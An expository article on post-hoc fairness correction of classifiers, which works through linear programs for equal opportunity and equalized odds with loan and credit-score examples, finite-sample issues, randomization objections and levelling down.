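# Linear programming for post-hoc fairness: estimating optimal fair remappings from finite samples

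## Group error rates and correction after training

Post-hoc fairness correction changes the outputs of a trained classifier so that it treats groups of people more equally. A classifier is a rule, usually learned from past cases, that predicts a fact about a person, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan or whether a defendant will reoffend. Classifiers often have higher error rates for some groups than for others. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (Xian, Wan and Zhao, 2025) cites the recidivism tool COMPAS, for which Angwin and colleagues found in 2016 that false positive rates were higher among people from marginalised groups.

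The correction leaves the classifier unchanged and uses its output and the person's group to produce a new output, sometimes at random. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, showed that the best probabilities for this step solve a linear program, a well-understood kind of optimisation problem. The program's inputs are rates in the whole population, but the classifier's owner has only a sample.

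### Cells and rates

Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 loan applicants and knows whether each would repay. (In practice, a bank seldom learns this about people it turned down.) Each applicant belongs to a group A, the value of a protected attribute such as race or sex, which is 0 or 1 in this example. The outcome Y is 1 for an applicant who would repay and 0 for one who would default. The base classifier is the trained model before any correction. It tries to predict Y, and its output Ŷ is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal.

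| Group (A) | Outcome (Y) | People | Approved (Ŷ = 1) | Refused (Ŷ = 0) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, repays | 400 | 320 | 80 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0, defaults | 200 | 40 | 160 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1, repays | 200 | 140 | 60 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0, defaults | 200 | 100 | 100 | 0.50 |

Each row is a cell, which contains the people who share one group and one true outcome. A cell's share of the population is P(Y = y, A = a), so these four cells hold 40%, 20%, 20% and 20% of the applicants. The last column gives group-conditional rates, the probability of a given output within one cell. The approval rate is the true positive rate (TPR) among people who would repay and the false positive rate (FPR) among people who would default. The classifier is less accurate for group 1 on both. It refuses 30% of the people in group 1 who would repay, compared with 20% in group 0, and approves 50% of those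 who would default, compared with 20% in group 0.

### Three criteria

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires equal approval rates whatever the true outcomes:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Equal opportunity applies the condition only to people whose true outcome is 1, so that true positive rates must match:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

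P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for both y = 0 and y = 1

The bank approves 360 of 600 applicants in group 0 and 240 of 400 in group 1. Both approval rates are 60%, so the classifier satisfies demographic parity exactly. It fails equal opportunity because the true positive rates are 0.80 in group 0 and 0.70 in group 1. It therefore also fails equalized odds, and the false positive rates differ by even more. If the bank approves 20 more good borrowers in group 1, that group's true positive rate rises to 0.80 and equal opportunity holds. However, the group's approval rate rises to 65%, so demographic parity fails. Equalized odds still fails because the false positive rates are unchanged.

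A better classifier would not remove the conflict between equalized odds and demographic parity. Two-thirds of group 0 would repay, compared with half of group 1, so a perfect classifier, with Ŷ = Y for everyone, would meet equalized odds but miss demographic parity by 17 percentage points. In general, if a share p of a group repays, the group's approval rate is FPR + p(TPR − FPR). Two groups with the same TPR and the same FPR therefore have equal approval rates only when p is the same in both, or when TPR = FPR, in which case the output carries no information about who repays.

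Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity rules out the perfect predictor and lets an institution choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, so long as the percentages match. For example, the bank approves 360 people in group 0, of whom 40 will default, and 240 in group 1, of whom 100 will default. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) set out the main criticism of equalized odds in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness. The criticism is that where groups differ in how often they repay, even the best possible predictor generally has unequal error rates, so equalising them makes decisions worse for somebody. They respond that the criterion draws attention to who is harmed by mistakes, but accept that it does no good if the recorded outcome itself reflects past injustice. Linear programming doesn't help in choosing between criteria, so someone has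 to make that choice first.

A classifier's owner often doesn't want exact equality or can't achieve it, so most methods limit the classifier's unfairness, the largest gap between groups in the rates that a criterion requires to be equal. The bank's classifier has an unfairness of 0 under demographic parity, 0.10 under equal opportunity and 0.30 under equalized odds. A program's tolerance, α, is the largest unfairness it allows. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, explain why the gap should compare rates within cells rather than shares of the whole population. If a cell contains only α/10 of the population, a limit of α on population shares allows any treatment of the people in it.

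### Changing the data, the training or the outputs

An owner who finds such gaps can act before, during or after training. Pre-processing changes the training data, for instance by giving some records more weight. In-processing changes the training, usually by adding a fairness condition to what the model optimises. Post-processing changes only the outputs of the finished model. Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022) collected 341 publications for *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*. Of these, 212 used in-processing, 123 pre-processing and 56 post-processing, with some using more than one.

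Correction after training is the least studied of these approaches, but it is sometimes the only one available. The method of Hardt and colleagues requires a sample of the classifier's outputs, groups and true outcomes to fit a correction, and only the output and group to apply it. It does not use the applicant's features or the model's internals. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, describes the usual situation in production, where a vendor retrains on its own schedule or an interface returns predictions without showing how the model was built. Closed-weight language models are a newer case, since their owners release only output tokens and, at best, the tokens' log probabilities.

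Even an owner with full access to a model may not want to retrain it. Cruz and Hardt (2023) found in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* that one popular in-processing method took about ten times as long to fit as the base model. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) point out in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* that in-processing also needs a new training run for every change in the balance between fairness and accuracy.

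Researchers disagree about how much accuracy post-processing loses. Sakata and Fukuchi write that existing methods often lose a good deal. Cruz and Hardt, who trained and evaluated 11,000 models on tabular data, found that post-processing the most accurate model matched or beat every pre-processing and in-processing method they tried. They attribute earlier results to the contrary to comparisons between methods with different base models or different fairness tolerances.

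The correction sometimes does badly. Woodworth and colleagues construct such a case, given here with convenient numbers. The outcome is 1 half of the time, the group matches the outcome for 95% of people, and a single feature matches it for 90%. A classifier that minimises mistakes will output the group and ignore the feature. Because that output is the same for every member of a group, any remapping that satisfies equalized odds must treat everybody alike, and it errs half of the time. A classifier that used the feature instead would satisfy equalized odds and err 10% of the time. The correction can use only the information that the classifier's output retains. Cruz and Hardt suspect that scores from modern methods retain nearly all of the relevant information on census-like tabular data.

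The correction also faces two objections unrelated to accuracy. It uses group membership openly, treating people with the same output differently according to their group. If it also randomizes, two people with identical records can receive different decisions. Xian and Zhao (2024) acknowledge in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* that people may see this as unfair in itself.

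### Linear programs

A linear program is the problem of minimising a linear function of some unknowns subject to linear equalities and inequalities. The function is the objective, the conditions are the constraints, and the points that satisfy every constraint make up the feasible region. "Linear" means that each unknown appears only multiplied by a fixed number, never squared or multiplied by another unknown.

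Suppose the bank wants to repair equal opportunity by changing only its decisions in group 1. Let u be the chance that it approves a group 1 applicant whom the base classifier approves, and v the chance that it approves one whom the base classifier refuses. These are mixing probabilities. A choice of u and v defines a remapping, which Hardt and colleagues call a derived predictor, and its output is Ỹ. Of the good borrowers in group 1, 70% arrive with an approval and 30% with a refusal, so their new true positive rate is 0.7u + 0.3v. With a tolerance of 0.04 around group 0's rate of 0.80, the fairness constraint is

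0.76 ≤ 0.7u + 0.3v ≤ 0.84

The objective is the number of mistakes in group 1. The bank approves 100u + 100v people who default and refuses 200 − 140u − 60v who would have repaid, for a total of 200 − 40u + 40v.

With u on the horizontal axis and v on the vertical axis, the possible remappings fill a square, because both are probabilities. The uncorrected classifier is at the bottom right corner, u = 1 and v = 0, where the number of mistakes is lowest, at 160. The fairness constraint limits remappings to a slanting band across the square. This feasible region is a four-sided figure towards the top right, and the uncorrected classifier lies outside it. Points with equal numbers of mistakes lie on lines that rise at 45 degrees, and the number falls as the line moves down and to the right. The last feasible point the line touches as it moves that way is the corner u = 1, v = 0.2, so this is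 the fair remapping with the fewest mistakes.

At that corner the bank keeps every approval in group 1 and also approves a random fifth of the refusals. This adds 12 good borrowers and 20 bad ones on average, so the number of mistakes rises from 160 to 168. The group's false positive rate also rises, from 0.50 to 0.60. Equal opportunity does not constrain this rate, but equalized odds does. A linear program for equalized odds that can change decisions in both groups has four unknowns instead of two.

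As in this example, at least one corner is optimal whenever the feasible region is bounded and not empty. If the sliding line is parallel to an edge, every point on that edge may be tied for the optimum. Solvers use this fact; the simplex method, for example, moves from corner to corner. The region is never empty when both groups' decisions can change, because approving nobody satisfies all three criteria.

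### The empirical program and its two failures

So far we have treated the 1,000 applicants as the whole population. More realistically, they are a sample, and 0.7 and 0.3 are sample frequencies. The empirical program is the linear program with sample frequencies in place of the unknown true rates.

Hardt and colleagues set aside the difference between sample and population rates. When output, group and outcome are all binary, eight numbers describe their joint distribution, and the paper judged that samples would give very accurate estimates of these numbers if groups and outcomes are reasonably balanced. A year later, Woodworth and colleagues observed that a classifier with equal rates on a sample will almost certainly have unequal rates in the population. A deterministic classifier may not be able to equalize the rates even on the sample. If two people in one group and three in the other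 have the same outcome, the possible approval rates for these people are 0, 1/2 and 1 in the first group and 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 in the second. The rates are equal only if the classifier approves all five people or none of them.

A remapping estimated by solving the empirical program can fail in the population in two ways. Its unfairness may exceed the tolerance, or its expected loss may be higher than necessary. Excess loss measures the second failure, and is the expected loss of the estimated remapping minus that of the best fair remapping. In the bank example, each mistake counts as a loss of 1.

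Suppose the remapping is still u = 1, v = 0.2, and every rate in the table is correct except group 1's true positive rate. The estimate of 0.70 comes from 200 people, so an error of 0.05 in either direction is not unusual. If the true rate is 0.65, the remapping raises it only to 0.72, leaving a gap to group 0 of 0.08, twice the tolerance. If the true rate is 0.75, the remapping raises it to 0.80 and closes the gap, but v = 0.04 would have been enough to meet the tolerance. The unnecessary approvals add 8 mistakes per 1,000 applicants, an excess loss of 0.008.

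In the case of 0.65, the estimated remapping makes about 3 fewer mistakes per 1,000 applicants than the best fair one, but only by breaking the fairness limit, so comparing their losses alone would be misleading. Xian and Zhao therefore bound excess loss and unfairness separately. In their analysis, errors in estimating the loss of each decision add only to the excess loss, while errors in estimating who belongs to which cell can also push the unfairness past the tolerance.

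Narla applied a standard post-processing tool, under a demographic parity constraint, to models from eight evaluations, including lending, criminal justice and health care. The tool reduced the gap between groups in 9 of the 14 cases where it began above 0.2, but widened it in 3 of the 4 where it began below 0.05. All five failures among the large gaps reversed when Narla either ignored very small groups or fitted the correction on data not used to train the model.

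## The equalized odds program: four probabilities and a worked solution

The bank in the earlier example achieved equal opportunity by changing decisions in one group. Equalized odds usually requires changes in both, so Hardt and colleagues' program has four unknowns, the mixing probabilities u₀ and v₀ for group 0 and u₁ and v₁ for group 1. As before, u applies to people the base classifier approves and v to people it refuses.

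### Building the program

A remapping uses only the base output and the group. Two people who share both therefore have the same chance of approval, even if one would repay and the other would default. Among the people in group a who would default, a share FPRₐ arrive with an approval and the rest with a refusal. The remapping therefore gives the group a new false positive rate of

FPRₐ uₐ + (1 − FPRₐ) vₐ

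and, by the same reasoning about the people who would repay, a new true positive rate of

TPRₐ uₐ + (1 − TPRₐ) vₐ

The old rates are fixed numbers, so the new rates are linear in the unknowns. Equalized odds sets them equal across the groups, which takes two equations:

FPR₀ u₀ + (1 − FPR₀) v₀ = FPR₁ u₁ + (1 − FPR₁) v₁

TPR₀ u₀ + (1 − TPR₀) v₀ = TPR₁ u₁ + (1 − TPR₁) v₁

The expected loss adds up over the four cells. If approving a defaulter costs c and refusing a good borrower costs d, group a contributes

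c × P(Y = 0, A = a) × (new FPRₐ) + d × P(Y = 1, A = a) × (1 − new TPRₐ)

which is linear as well. The printed proof in Hardt and colleagues' paper contains a slip at this step. It multiplies the base classifier's joint probabilities by the overall chance of a flip, which is valid only if flips are independent of the base output and the true outcome. Adding up the loss cell by cell avoids the problem, and their conclusion stands.

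The four unknowns must also lie between 0 and 1, which completes the program. A corner of a feasible region in four dimensions satisfies at least four constraints with equality. Two of these are the fairness equations, so at least two of the four probabilities at a corner equal 0 or 1. The bank therefore never needs to randomize for more than two of the four combinations of group and base output.

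### Two overlapping quadrilaterals

The program can also be drawn in two dimensions, as a square with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. The base classifier's performance in each group is a point in this square. Four remappings of a group are deterministic. Keeping the base outputs puts the group at (FPR, TPR), reversing them puts it at (1 − FPR, 1 − TPR), approving everybody puts it at (1, 1), and refusing everybody puts it at (0, 0).

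Every other remapping is a random mixture of these four, and *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (2021) presents the method this way. A group can therefore reach any point in the quadrilateral with those corners. The quadrilateral is wider when the base output is more informative about the outcome. If the output is uninformative within a group, TPR equals FPR and the quadrilateral collapses onto the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

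Equalized odds requires both groups to land on the same point, so the solution must lie where the two quadrilaterals overlap. They always share the diagonal, where the decision ignores the base output. Tang and Zhang (2022) proved in *Attainability and Optimality* that, under mild assumptions, correcting a classifier that is informative within each group always leaves a solution better than the diagonal. In Woodworth and colleagues' example, the output only repeats the group, so the quadrilaterals share nothing but the diagonal.

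### A worked solution

Suppose a classifier has a false positive rate of 0.10 and a true positive rate of 0.60 in group 0, and rates of 0.30 and 0.85 in group 1. The groups are equal in size and half of each would repay, so each cell holds a quarter of the people. Every mistake costs 1. The program is then to minimise the error rate

0.5 − 0.125u₀ + 0.125v₀ − 0.1375u₁ + 0.1375v₁

subject to

0.10u₀ + 0.90v₀ = 0.30u₁ + 0.70v₁

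0.60u₀ + 0.40v₀ = 0.85u₁ + 0.15v₁

with all four unknowns between 0 and 1. The uncorrected classifier has u = 1 and v = 0 in both groups and an error rate of 0.2375, but it satisfies neither equation.

Group 0's quadrilateral has corners (0, 0), (0.10, 0.60), (1, 1) and (0.90, 0.40). Group 1's has corners (0, 0), (0.30, 0.85), (1, 1) and (0.70, 0.15). Neither group can reach the other's starting point. The upper boundary of the overlap follows group 1's left edge, TPR = 2.833 × FPR, from (0, 0) to (0.233, 0.659). It then follows group 0's top edge, TPR = 0.556 + 0.444 × FPR, to (1, 1).

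Points with equal error lie on lines that rise at 45 degrees, and the error falls as the line moves up and to the left. The left edge of the overlap is steeper than 45 degrees and the top edge is shallower, so the error is lowest where the two edges cross. Group 0 reaches this point by mixing its base outputs with "approve everybody", so u₀ = 1 and v₀ = (0.2326 − 0.10)/0.90 = 0.147. Group 1 reaches it by mixing its base outputs with "refuse everybody", so v₁ = 0 and u₁ = 0.2326/0.30 = 0.775.

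Group 0 keeps all its approvals and 14.7% of its refusals become approvals, while group 1 keeps 77.5% of its approvals. With 1,000 people in each cell, the average effect is as follows.

| Group | Outcome | Approved before | Approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | repays | 600 | 659 |
| 0 | defaults | 100 | 233 |
| 1 | repays | 850 | 659 |
| 1 | defaults | 300 | 233 |

The overall error rate rises from 23.8% to 28.7%. It rises in both groups, which started at 25.0% (group 0) and 22.5% (group 1). Group 0 gets 59 more loans for people who would repay and 133 more for people who would default. Tang and Zhang note that correction often leaves every group performing worse than the weakest group did at the start, as it does here.

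The same corner stays optimal as long as a bad loan costs between 0.44 and 2.83 times as much as a lost good borrower, because those are the slopes of the two edges that meet there. Above 2.83 the optimal fair rule is to refuse everybody, and below 0.44 it is to approve everybody.

### The program in released software

*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes randomized correction as now a standard tool for equalizing error rates. One widely used version, in IBM's open-source fairness toolkit AIF360, has a "fit" step that takes a sample of people with their true labels and the classifier's predictions, and a "predict" step that changes the predicted labels of new people.

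The fit step in IBM's *eq_odds_postprocessing.py* (2018), which adapts earlier code by Geoff Pleiss, closely follows the derivation above. It computes each group's true and false positive rates and the share of the group whose true label is positive, using sample frequencies. It then calls linprog, SciPy's linear programming solver, with four objective coefficients, eight inequalities that keep the probabilities between 0 and 1, and the two fairness equations. The code for these equations includes extra terms, but they are always zero because each multiplies conditions that cannot both hold for one person, such as a base approval and a base refusal.

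For the worked example the four coefficients are −0.5, 0.5, −0.55 and 0.55. These are four times the coefficients in the error rate above, so the solver finds the same solution. The two match only because the cells are equal in size. The code adds up FPR − TPR for the two groups without weighting by group size or by how many people would repay. If only a fifth of each group would repay and the rates stayed the same, refusing everybody would be wrong for 20% of people, and no fair remapping would do better. The software would still return (0.233, 0.659), which is wrong for 25.4%. A bank may well prefer that rule, despite its higher error rate, to one that lends to nobody.

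The code imposes exact equality and makes no allowance for sampling error in the rates. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) acknowledges that ignoring this error is common in research too.

The predict step departs from the theory in a way that matters more in practice. The theory draws separately for each person, but the predict step counts the people in a batch who share a group and a base output, multiplies by the probability of a change, rounds down, and changes that many labels at random. In a large batch, this keeps the share of changes close to its target. In a batch of one, the number rounds down to zero, so a bank that ran the code on each application as it arrived would get the base classifier's decisions back, with the original gap between the groups. In the worked example, a batch needs at least seven refused people from group 0 before any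 of them is approved.

### Decisions by lottery

In the corrected example, chance decides which of the refused people in group 0 get a loan, even among those with identical records. Small, Sokol and colleagues (2023) object to this kind of rule in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*. Their main example is a credit-score loan classifier that satisfies equalized odds by giving everybody between two thresholds the same chance of approval. A white applicant with a score of 49.5 has the same 50% chance as one with 25, who is 6.6 times more likely to default. An applicant with 24.5 has no chance, though they are only 1.03 times more likely to default than the one with 25.

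They also object that the lotteries differ by group. In their example, some black applicants have a 97.2% chance of approval but no white applicant does, and no black applicant gets the 50% chance. Small and colleagues propose a criterion of equalized individual odds, under which any chance open to one group must be open to the others. The worked example also violates this criterion, because the chances are 100% and 14.7% in group 0 but 77.5% and 0% in group 1.

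Lotteries also encourage people to apply repeatedly, a weakness that *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (Wu, Chen and Liu, 2022) points out. If the bank held a new draw for each application, a refused person in group 0 would have a better than even chance of approval after five tries.

The main argument for randomness is that equalized odds is usually impossible without it. A deterministic remapping of a yes-or-no output has only four options per group, the corners of the quadrilateral. In the example, every choice of one option for each group has an unfairness of at least the original 0.25, except approving everybody or refusing everybody. Tang and Zhang showed that a deterministic rule that uses all of a person's features generally fails too, because it must approve exactly the same share of both groups among people with the same true outcome. Randomness can also reduce mistakes under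 other criteria. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) gives an example in which the only deterministic rules that satisfy demographic parity approve everybody or nobody and are wrong half of the time, while a randomized rule that satisfies it is wrong 3/8 of the time.

Xian and Zhao suggest that anyone who wants a deterministic rule could allow some unfairness and tune the tolerance. This can work well with their method, which starts from a score for each person. With only a yes-or-no output, a tolerance makes the lottery smaller but does not end it. Allowing a gap of 0.05 in the worked example lowers the error rate from 28.7% to 27.6%, but the lottery still turns 10.5% of group 0's refusals into approvals and 18.6% of group 1's approvals into refusals. The lottery disappears only at a tolerance of 0.25, which leaves the original predictions unchanged.

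Another way to remove the randomness is to give each person the most likely output. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) does this for a score-based method whose outputs are already nearly deterministic. In the worked example, this would turn 14.7% into a refusal and 77.5% into an approval, restoring the base classifier. *Bias Mitigation Post-processing for Individual and Group Fairness* (2018) describes a different deterministic method, reject option classification. Among people whose scores are close to the threshold, it approves everyone in one group and refuses everyone in the other. Its target is the groups' approval rates, not equalized odds.

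Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan (2019), in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, studied how closely a fixed rule can imitate a random one. As Wu and colleagues describe it, the fixed rule uses a hash function to turn a person's data into a number that looks random but never changes, and approves the person if their approval probability is at least that number. The same data always lead to the same decision, and the groups' overall rates stay close to those of the random rule when the hash spreads people widely. However, two people with almost identical data get unrelated numbers, and Wu and colleagues proved that this can be nearly as bad for treating similar people alike as deciding by coin toss.

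They also analysed a simpler rule that draws one random number for everybody. It treats similar people as much alike as the lottery does, but the overall rates vary more from draw to draw. In the worked example, the bank has a 22.5% chance of drawing a number above 0.775 and refusing everybody in group 1, and a 14.7% chance of drawing one below 0.147 and approving everybody in group 0. Otherwise it uses the base classifier unchanged. The rule is fair on average over the draws, but none of the rules the bank might end up using is fair. Wu and colleagues' own method is a compromise that uses a hash that tends to give similar people the same number.

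Two other methods keep some uncertainty but use it better. Small and colleagues replace the fixed chance between two thresholds with a curve that rises smoothly with the score. On their credit data, this made an applicant with a score of 49.5 2.6 to 5.25 times more likely to get a loan than one with a score of 25, with almost no change in accuracy or equalized odds. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (2018) lets the classifier hand some cases to a separate process, such as a human reviewer, and shows that error rates on the remaining cases can then match across groups. Both methods need scores. A bank that has only yes-or-no outputs must choose between randomizing some decisions and accepting unequal error rates, unless it brings in other information about each applicant.

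Tang and Zhang warn that people can misuse any random rule until its results are effectively deterministic, and therefore generally unfair. They recommend finer criteria than equalized odds for high-stakes decisions about individuals.

### Making the better-served group worse off

Equalizing error rates can also make decisions less accurate for one group without making them more accurate for the other. In the first example, the bank's classifier had false and true positive rates of 0.20 and 0.80 in group 0, and 0.50 and 0.70 in group 1. Group 1's quadrilateral lies inside group 0's, and the best fair point is group 1's current one, so the program changes only group 0's decisions. Per 1,000 applicants, on average, 40 good borrowers in group 0 lose their loans, 60 people in group 0 who will default get one, and the number of mistakes rises from 280 to 380.

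Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer risk and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. A hospital can first mark more Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but causes some unnecessary scans. Once going further would reduce accuracy too much, a fairness method closes the remaining gap by moving some white patients from high risk to low risk. More cancers go undetected, and no Black patient benefits. Mittelstadt and colleagues object only to losses like these, which bring no gains to another group. The objection would not apply in the same way to a bank with a fixed number of loans, where refusing one person frees a loan for another.

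They trace the problem to combining a fairness criterion that requires only that two numbers be equal with an objective that rewards accuracy. The way to equalize that loses the least accuracy is to change the least certain decisions in both groups. The worked example shows the same effect under equal opportunity, where a program that minimizes mistakes leaves group 0's decisions unchanged and cuts group 1's true positive rate from 0.85 to 0.60.

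| Rule in the worked example | Group 0 (FPR, TPR) | Group 1 (FPR, TPR) | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.10, 0.60 | 0.30, 0.85 | 23.8% |
| Equalized odds | 0.23, 0.66 | 0.23, 0.66 | 28.7% |
| Equal opportunity | 0.10, 0.60 | 0.21, 0.60 | 27.8% |
| Equal opportunity, with group 1 unchanged | 0.66, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.85 | 31.6% |
| True positive rate of at least 0.70 in each group | 0.33, 0.70 | 0.30, 0.85 | 26.9% |

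Levelling down also occurs with methods that act before or during training. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code for such methods from AIF360 and Fairlearn, another popular toolkit, and in each case the gap narrowed partly because the better-served group did worse. They add that researchers usually report only the gap, which hides the loss. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) proposes a method that levels down openly, by replacing individual predictions with the group's average for a random subset of the better-served group. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that a system Meta adopted under a legal settlement improved its compliance metrics but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities.

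Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates in place of equality. *OxonFair* (2024), a software toolkit, supports such minimums, and its example requires a true positive rate of at least 0.70 in every group. This condition is linear in the mixing probabilities, so the problem is still a linear program. In the worked example, it produces fewer mistakes than either equality criterion and takes no approvals away from group 1, but leaves a gap of 0.15 between the groups' true positive rates. Whether that gap is acceptable depends on why equality mattered.

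*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests keeping the equality requirement and adding a baseline for each group that rules out levelling down. For equal opportunity this is possible but expensive, as the fourth row of the table shows. For equalized odds it is impossible in both the bank's case and the worked example, because neither bank can equalize the two groups' rates without making at least one group worse off on some rate.

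Hardt and colleagues saw the loss of accuracy partly as an incentive to collect better data, because under equalized odds a bank that predicts badly for one group loses accuracy in all groups. They advise using the correction only when better features and more data are no longer an option. *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (2019) cites earlier work that likewise traces discrimination to unequal predictive power and recommends collecting more data.

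Better data could bring a large gain. Suppose they raised group 0's true positive rate in the worked example from 0.60 to 0.80, with the same false positive rate. The two groups would then meet at (0.298, 0.844), group 1 would keep 99.3% of its approvals, and the error rate under equalized odds would be 22.7%, below the uncorrected classifier's 23.8%. Until better data are available, the people whom the correction refuses bear part of the burden.

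Better training can also help without new data. Tang and Zhang proved that, with the same loss and the same features, a classifier trained under equalized odds does no worse than one corrected afterwards. Cruz and Hardt's experiments suggest this advantage is often small in practice, at least when the correction starts from scores.

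## Credit scores: correcting a whole range of scores

When a classifier gives only yes-or-no outputs, a bank has few ways to correct them. Many lenders instead have a score for each applicant and approve those above a threshold. Moving the threshold uses information that a yes-or-no output discards, so the correction usually reduces accuracy less. Hardt and colleagues tried this on American credit scores, with race as the group.

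Their data come from the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007). Its staff obtained the credit records of 301,536 people from TransUnion, a credit-reporting agency, as of June 2003. TransUnion also supplied its TransRisk scores, but about 20% of the people had none, mostly because they had too few active accounts. Updated records from December 2004 showed who had since fallen behind on payments. Data on race came from Social Security card applications. Before 1981 the form offered only "white", "black" and "other", so the staff used a statistical model to assign many older applicants to today's categories.

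Hardt and colleagues used four groups: Asian, black, Hispanic and white. The outcome is 0 for people who left a debt unpaid for at least 90 days on any account and 1 for everyone else.

### Five lending rules

Lenders commonly use a score of 620 as the cutoff for prime loans, which corresponds to a default rate of 18% on this measure. (The chance of default on any one new loan is about 2%.) Hardt and colleagues therefore assumed a lender who breaks even on people with an 82% chance of not defaulting. For this lender, a loan to someone who defaults loses about 4.6 times (82/18) as much as a loan to anyone else earns. They then found the most profitable thresholds under each of five rules.

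| Rule | What the thresholds must achieve | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Nothing; each race has its own break-even threshold | 100% |
| Race-blind | One threshold for everybody | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | The same share of non-defaulters qualifies in each race | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | The same shares of non-defaulters and of defaulters qualify in each race | 80.2% |
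| Demographic parity | The same share of each race qualifies | 69.8% |

The race-blind rule loses a little profit because the same score corresponds to slightly different risk in different groups. The Federal Reserve found that black people defaulted more often, on average, than others with similar scores, and Asian people less often. The rule also leaves a large gap in opportunity, since black people who would not default are much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would not. Demographic parity reverses that gap, making black people who would not default more likely to qualify.

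Equal opportunity costs the lender 7.2% of its maximum profit, less than a quarter of the cost of demographic parity. Equalized odds costs 19.8%. The scores predict default best for white people, and the lender can still profit from that accuracy under equal opportunity. Under equalized odds, it must classify everybody as badly as it classifies the group whose defaults are hardest to predict. It also lends more cautiously, so people in every group who would repay find it slightly harder to get a loan.

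These figures describe a hypothetical lender. A real one might not be able to follow most of the rules, because all of them except the race-blind rule require the applicant's race, and federal law generally prohibits lenders from collecting it on applications for credit other than mortgages.

### Curves, hulls and mixed thresholds

The cost of equalized odds is easiest to see in the same square of false and true positive rates as before. If R is the score, a threshold t puts group a at the point

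Cₐ(t) = ( P(R > t | A = a, Y = 0), P(R > t | A = a, Y = 1) )

As the threshold falls from the top of the scale to the bottom, this point moves from (0, 0), where the lender refuses everybody, to (1, 1), where it approves everybody. The path is the group's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The more accurate the score, the closer the curve comes to the top left corner.

A lender can also pick between two thresholds at random, which gives the group a point on the straight line between two points of its curve. The convex hull of the curve is the set of all points the lender can reach with such mixtures. It fills the space between the diagonal and the curve and bridges any dents in the curve with straight lines.

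Equal opportunity requires the groups' points to be at the same height in the square. If the curves are continuous, a horizontal line at any height crosses each of them, so the lender needs only one threshold per group. The lender can then move the line up or down to find the height with the lowest loss.

Under equalized odds, one threshold per group is enough only where the groups' ROC curves meet, which may be only at the two ends. Elsewhere, the lender has to move a group with a higher curve to a point inside that curve's convex hull by mixing two thresholds. It refuses people below the lower threshold, approves people above the upper one, and approves those in between with a fixed probability. The best points that all groups can share lie on the lowest of their curves at each false positive rate.

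### The program for a finite set of scores

The loss is still linear in the two rates, but the feasible region now has a curved edge, so no finite list of linear constraints can describe it. Hardt and colleagues noted that the problem as stated is therefore no longer a linear program. They solved it by ternary search, which compares the loss at two trial points, discards the part of the range that cannot contain the minimum, and repeats.

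But real scores take a limited number of values. Responsibly's *Demo*, part of a software toolkit for auditing fairness, presents the public version of the credit data in half-point steps from 0 to 100. That makes 201 values, so each group's curve has at most 202 points and its hull is a polygon.

Let Fₐⱼ and Tₐⱼ be the false and true positive rates of group a at threshold j. The unknowns are the weights λₐⱼ, the probability that the lender applies threshold j to a member of group a. The group's new rates are

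FPRₐ = Σⱼ λₐⱼ Fₐⱼ and TPRₐ = Σⱼ λₐⱼ Tₐⱼ

If approving a defaulter costs c and refusing a good borrower costs d, as before, the program is to minimise

Σₐ [ c × P(Y = 0, A = a) × FPRₐ + d × P(Y = 1, A = a) × (1 − TPRₐ) ]

subject to

- λₐⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ λₐⱼ = 1 for every group a
- FPRₐ − FPRₐ′ ≤ α and TPRₐ − TPRₐ′ ≤ α for every two groups a and a′, in both orders

For the credit data this means at most 808 unknowns, and fewer in practice, because only the corners of each hull matter. Hardt and colleagues' published formula for a score leaves out the shares of people who would default and who would repay, so it is correct only if those shares are equal. Cruz and Hardt include the shares, add the tolerance, and solve for each group's point instead of the weights.

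Suppose the approvals in the earlier worked example came from a score with three values. In group 0 the bank approved only applicants with high scores, and in group 1 it approved those with high or middle scores, because these rules produce the fewest mistakes in each group.

| Scores approved | Group 0 (FPR, TPR) | Group 1 (FPR, TPR) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| High | 0.10, 0.60 | 0.05, 0.40 |
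| High and middle | 0.30, 0.78 | 0.30, 0.85 |
| All | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Under exact equalized odds, both groups move to (0.22, 0.71). The bank approves every high score, 61% of middle scores in group 0 and 69% in group 1, and no low scores. The error rate is 25.6%, compared with 28.7% when the correction used only the approvals and 23.8% before any correction.

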